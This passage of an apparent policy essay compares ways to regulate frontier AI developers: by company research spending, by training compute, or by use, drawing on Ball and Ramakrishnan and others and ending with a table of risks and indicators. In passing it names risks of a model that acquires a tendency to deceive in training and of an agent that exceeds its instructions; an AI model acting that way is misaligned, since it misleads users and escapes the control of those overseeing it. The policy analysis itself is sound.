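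Supervisors' limited attention is a good reason to set priorities, but a weaker reason to exempt frontier developers, because there are so few of them. The Fed's community portfolio has 3,316 firms, while *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discussed below, counts five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that each such company carries out only one or two frontier training runs a year. The regulator's workload may not stay this small, because forecasts suggest that many more models will be trained with over 10^26 operations by 2030. Examining each company rather than each model would save some of the regulator's time.

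### The case for regulating large developers as companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. Ball is a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan is at Yale University.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance because both change constantly. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug takes years to develop and, once it has shipped, little the company does can make it more dangerous. In banking, regulators supervise the bank itself, because a breakdown in its controls can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, since attackers keep finding new ways to misuse or manipulate models already in service.

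A rule about individual models can also fail to cover dangers that arise elsewhere in the company. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but can explain how to make a biological threat.

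Compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a failed training run should count, and whether a small model should fall under the rules because a larger one designed it. States could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not in another.

Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Counting planned spending avoids much of the delay in a revenue test. A laboratory that raised $3 billion in January and planned to spend $1.5 billion of it on this research that year would be covered immediately, even with no customers.

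The duties could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. As one intermediate option, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, much as the Fed requires at large banks. They do not endorse any particular set of duties.

A developer might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as banking law's tests of common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is a good answer to the use of shell companies, but a developer could also label some research as ordinary product work, and the regulator would need to examine its accounts to detect this.

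The comparison with finance supports regulating each company as a whole, but it doesn't show that small companies should be exempt, because American regulators supervise even the smallest insured banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore need other reasons for a high threshold. They want to protect startups, save regulators' time and focus on the companies where new kinds of danger are most likely to appear first.

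### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models if powerful capabilities spread to many smaller developers. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how such models should be regulated. If only a manageable number of companies had them, lawmakers could write separate rules for those companies. If almost anyone could have them, governments might consider strict limits on owning and using them, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models for defence.

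Ball's own forecast suggests that this problem could arrive soon. In his earlier paper, he expects an expensive capability to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. A capability that cost $1 billion to develop would then cost $100 million a year later and $10 million the year after that. A slower estimate delays the problem only a little. If training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, and computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the cost falls tenfold in about 1.7 years.

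Rules for the largest developers could still give others time to prepare. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from LawAI, suggests that responsible development at the frontier may let people understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread to more developers. This helps only if governments and companies use the time. A hospital, for example, would need to fix its software before a small developer publishes a model that can break into it.

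### Replies from defenders of model and use rules

Many defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, would use them only as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise opposes using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. On this view, it is acceptable for a compute threshold to cover some harmless models, because a capability test can exempt them from further duties.

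Heim and Koessler also have a good reply on evasion. A developer that uses less compute to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, so avoiding the rule also reduces the danger, as it does when a chemical firm stores less chlorine to escape regulation. If the threshold were based on research spending, a developer could avoid it by moving the spending into another budget and still get the same model. Cloud providers can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or the design of its model. But avoiding a compute threshold reduces the danger only if the developer's methods stay the same, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

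The two sides are closer than they seem. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a law could apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate all of that developer's risky activities. They think this could be a sensible step towards a law based on company characteristics alone.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want to examine whole companies, including their security, internal use of models and decision-making. But they would set the depth of the audit by how advanced a company's systems are. They count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They recommend a basic audit for frontier AI in general, and a deeper one, with more access to confidential information, for the companies closest to the state of the art. The rules would still be proportionate, but a small company with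 a leading model would get the deeper audit.

Defenders of use-based rules object to regulating AI development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, notes that no single law governs how to build a computer, but the law punishes people who use one to commit a crime. Use-based rules also cover harm from simple systems. Tech Policy Press points to algorithms in education and government that needed little compute, and argues that a system's risks depend on its design, purpose and setting. A regulator who looked only at large developers would miss a school that graded its students with a crude program.

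A commentary in Fortune (2026) raises a related objection to testing models before release. It argues that nobody can predict everything a system might do with tools that don't exist yet, and proposes managing safety continuously, as is done for people in consequential jobs such as medicine. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release. The proposal is less helpful for a model with published weights, because the developer can't monitor most of the copies.

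Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that use-based rules can burden far more people. A proposed Texas law, HB 1709, would have required a risk plan and an impact assessment for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. They argue that a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad. Users also can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. And punishing a terrorist after an attack does not help the victims, so use-based rules work best for limited harms that courts can put right.

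### Matching the indicator to the risk

Different risks need different indicators. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) objects to regulating AI as a single thing, because rules work differently at different layers of the technology. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. The table applies this idea to the main risks.

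| Risk | Does it grow with the developer's size? | Suitable indicator |
|---|---|---|
| An outage or hidden flaw at a provider that many people depend on | Yes | Number of users, and customers that run critical infrastructure |
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Not reliably | Capability tests, with a low compute threshold to decide which models to test |
| An agent that exceeds its instructions | Partly, because more copies can do more damage | Tests of how well it acts alone, and the systems it can access |
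| Theft of a model or training method | Partly, because large developers often have more worth stealing | Capability of the models it holds, and research spending |
| Unknown dangers in the most advanced models | Mostly, while advanced research remains expensive | Research spending or training compute |
| Unfair decisions in hiring or lending | No | Type of use |

Wide dependence on an AI system is the closest match to systemic importance in banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations use and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attack on it could disrupt much of the economy even if the model had no unusual ability to cause a catastrophe. A score like the hypothetical one for AI developers would suit this risk. Users are hard to count before release, but that matters little for duties such as outage planning.

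Before a model is released, regulators need an indicator of whether it could help with weapons. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update the definition regularly. She also wants the category to stay small and follow the most advanced models. For weapons, though, the regulator should fix the level of danger at which a model is covered and let the number of covered models grow, since older models stay dangerous.

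A developer could then have some duties without others. A twenty-person laboratory whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would need strong security and tests before release, but no plan for a nationwide outage. A company that provides a harmless model to thousands of hospitals would need the outage plan but could skip the most expensive tests for weapons risks. Similarly, a bank with more than $100 billion in assets can face stricter Fed liquidity rules solely because it relies heavily on short-term funding.

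Revenue would still be useful for deciding who pays for testing. A small developer's lack of money is a good reason for the government to pay for the first round of tests, but it does not make the developer's model safer.
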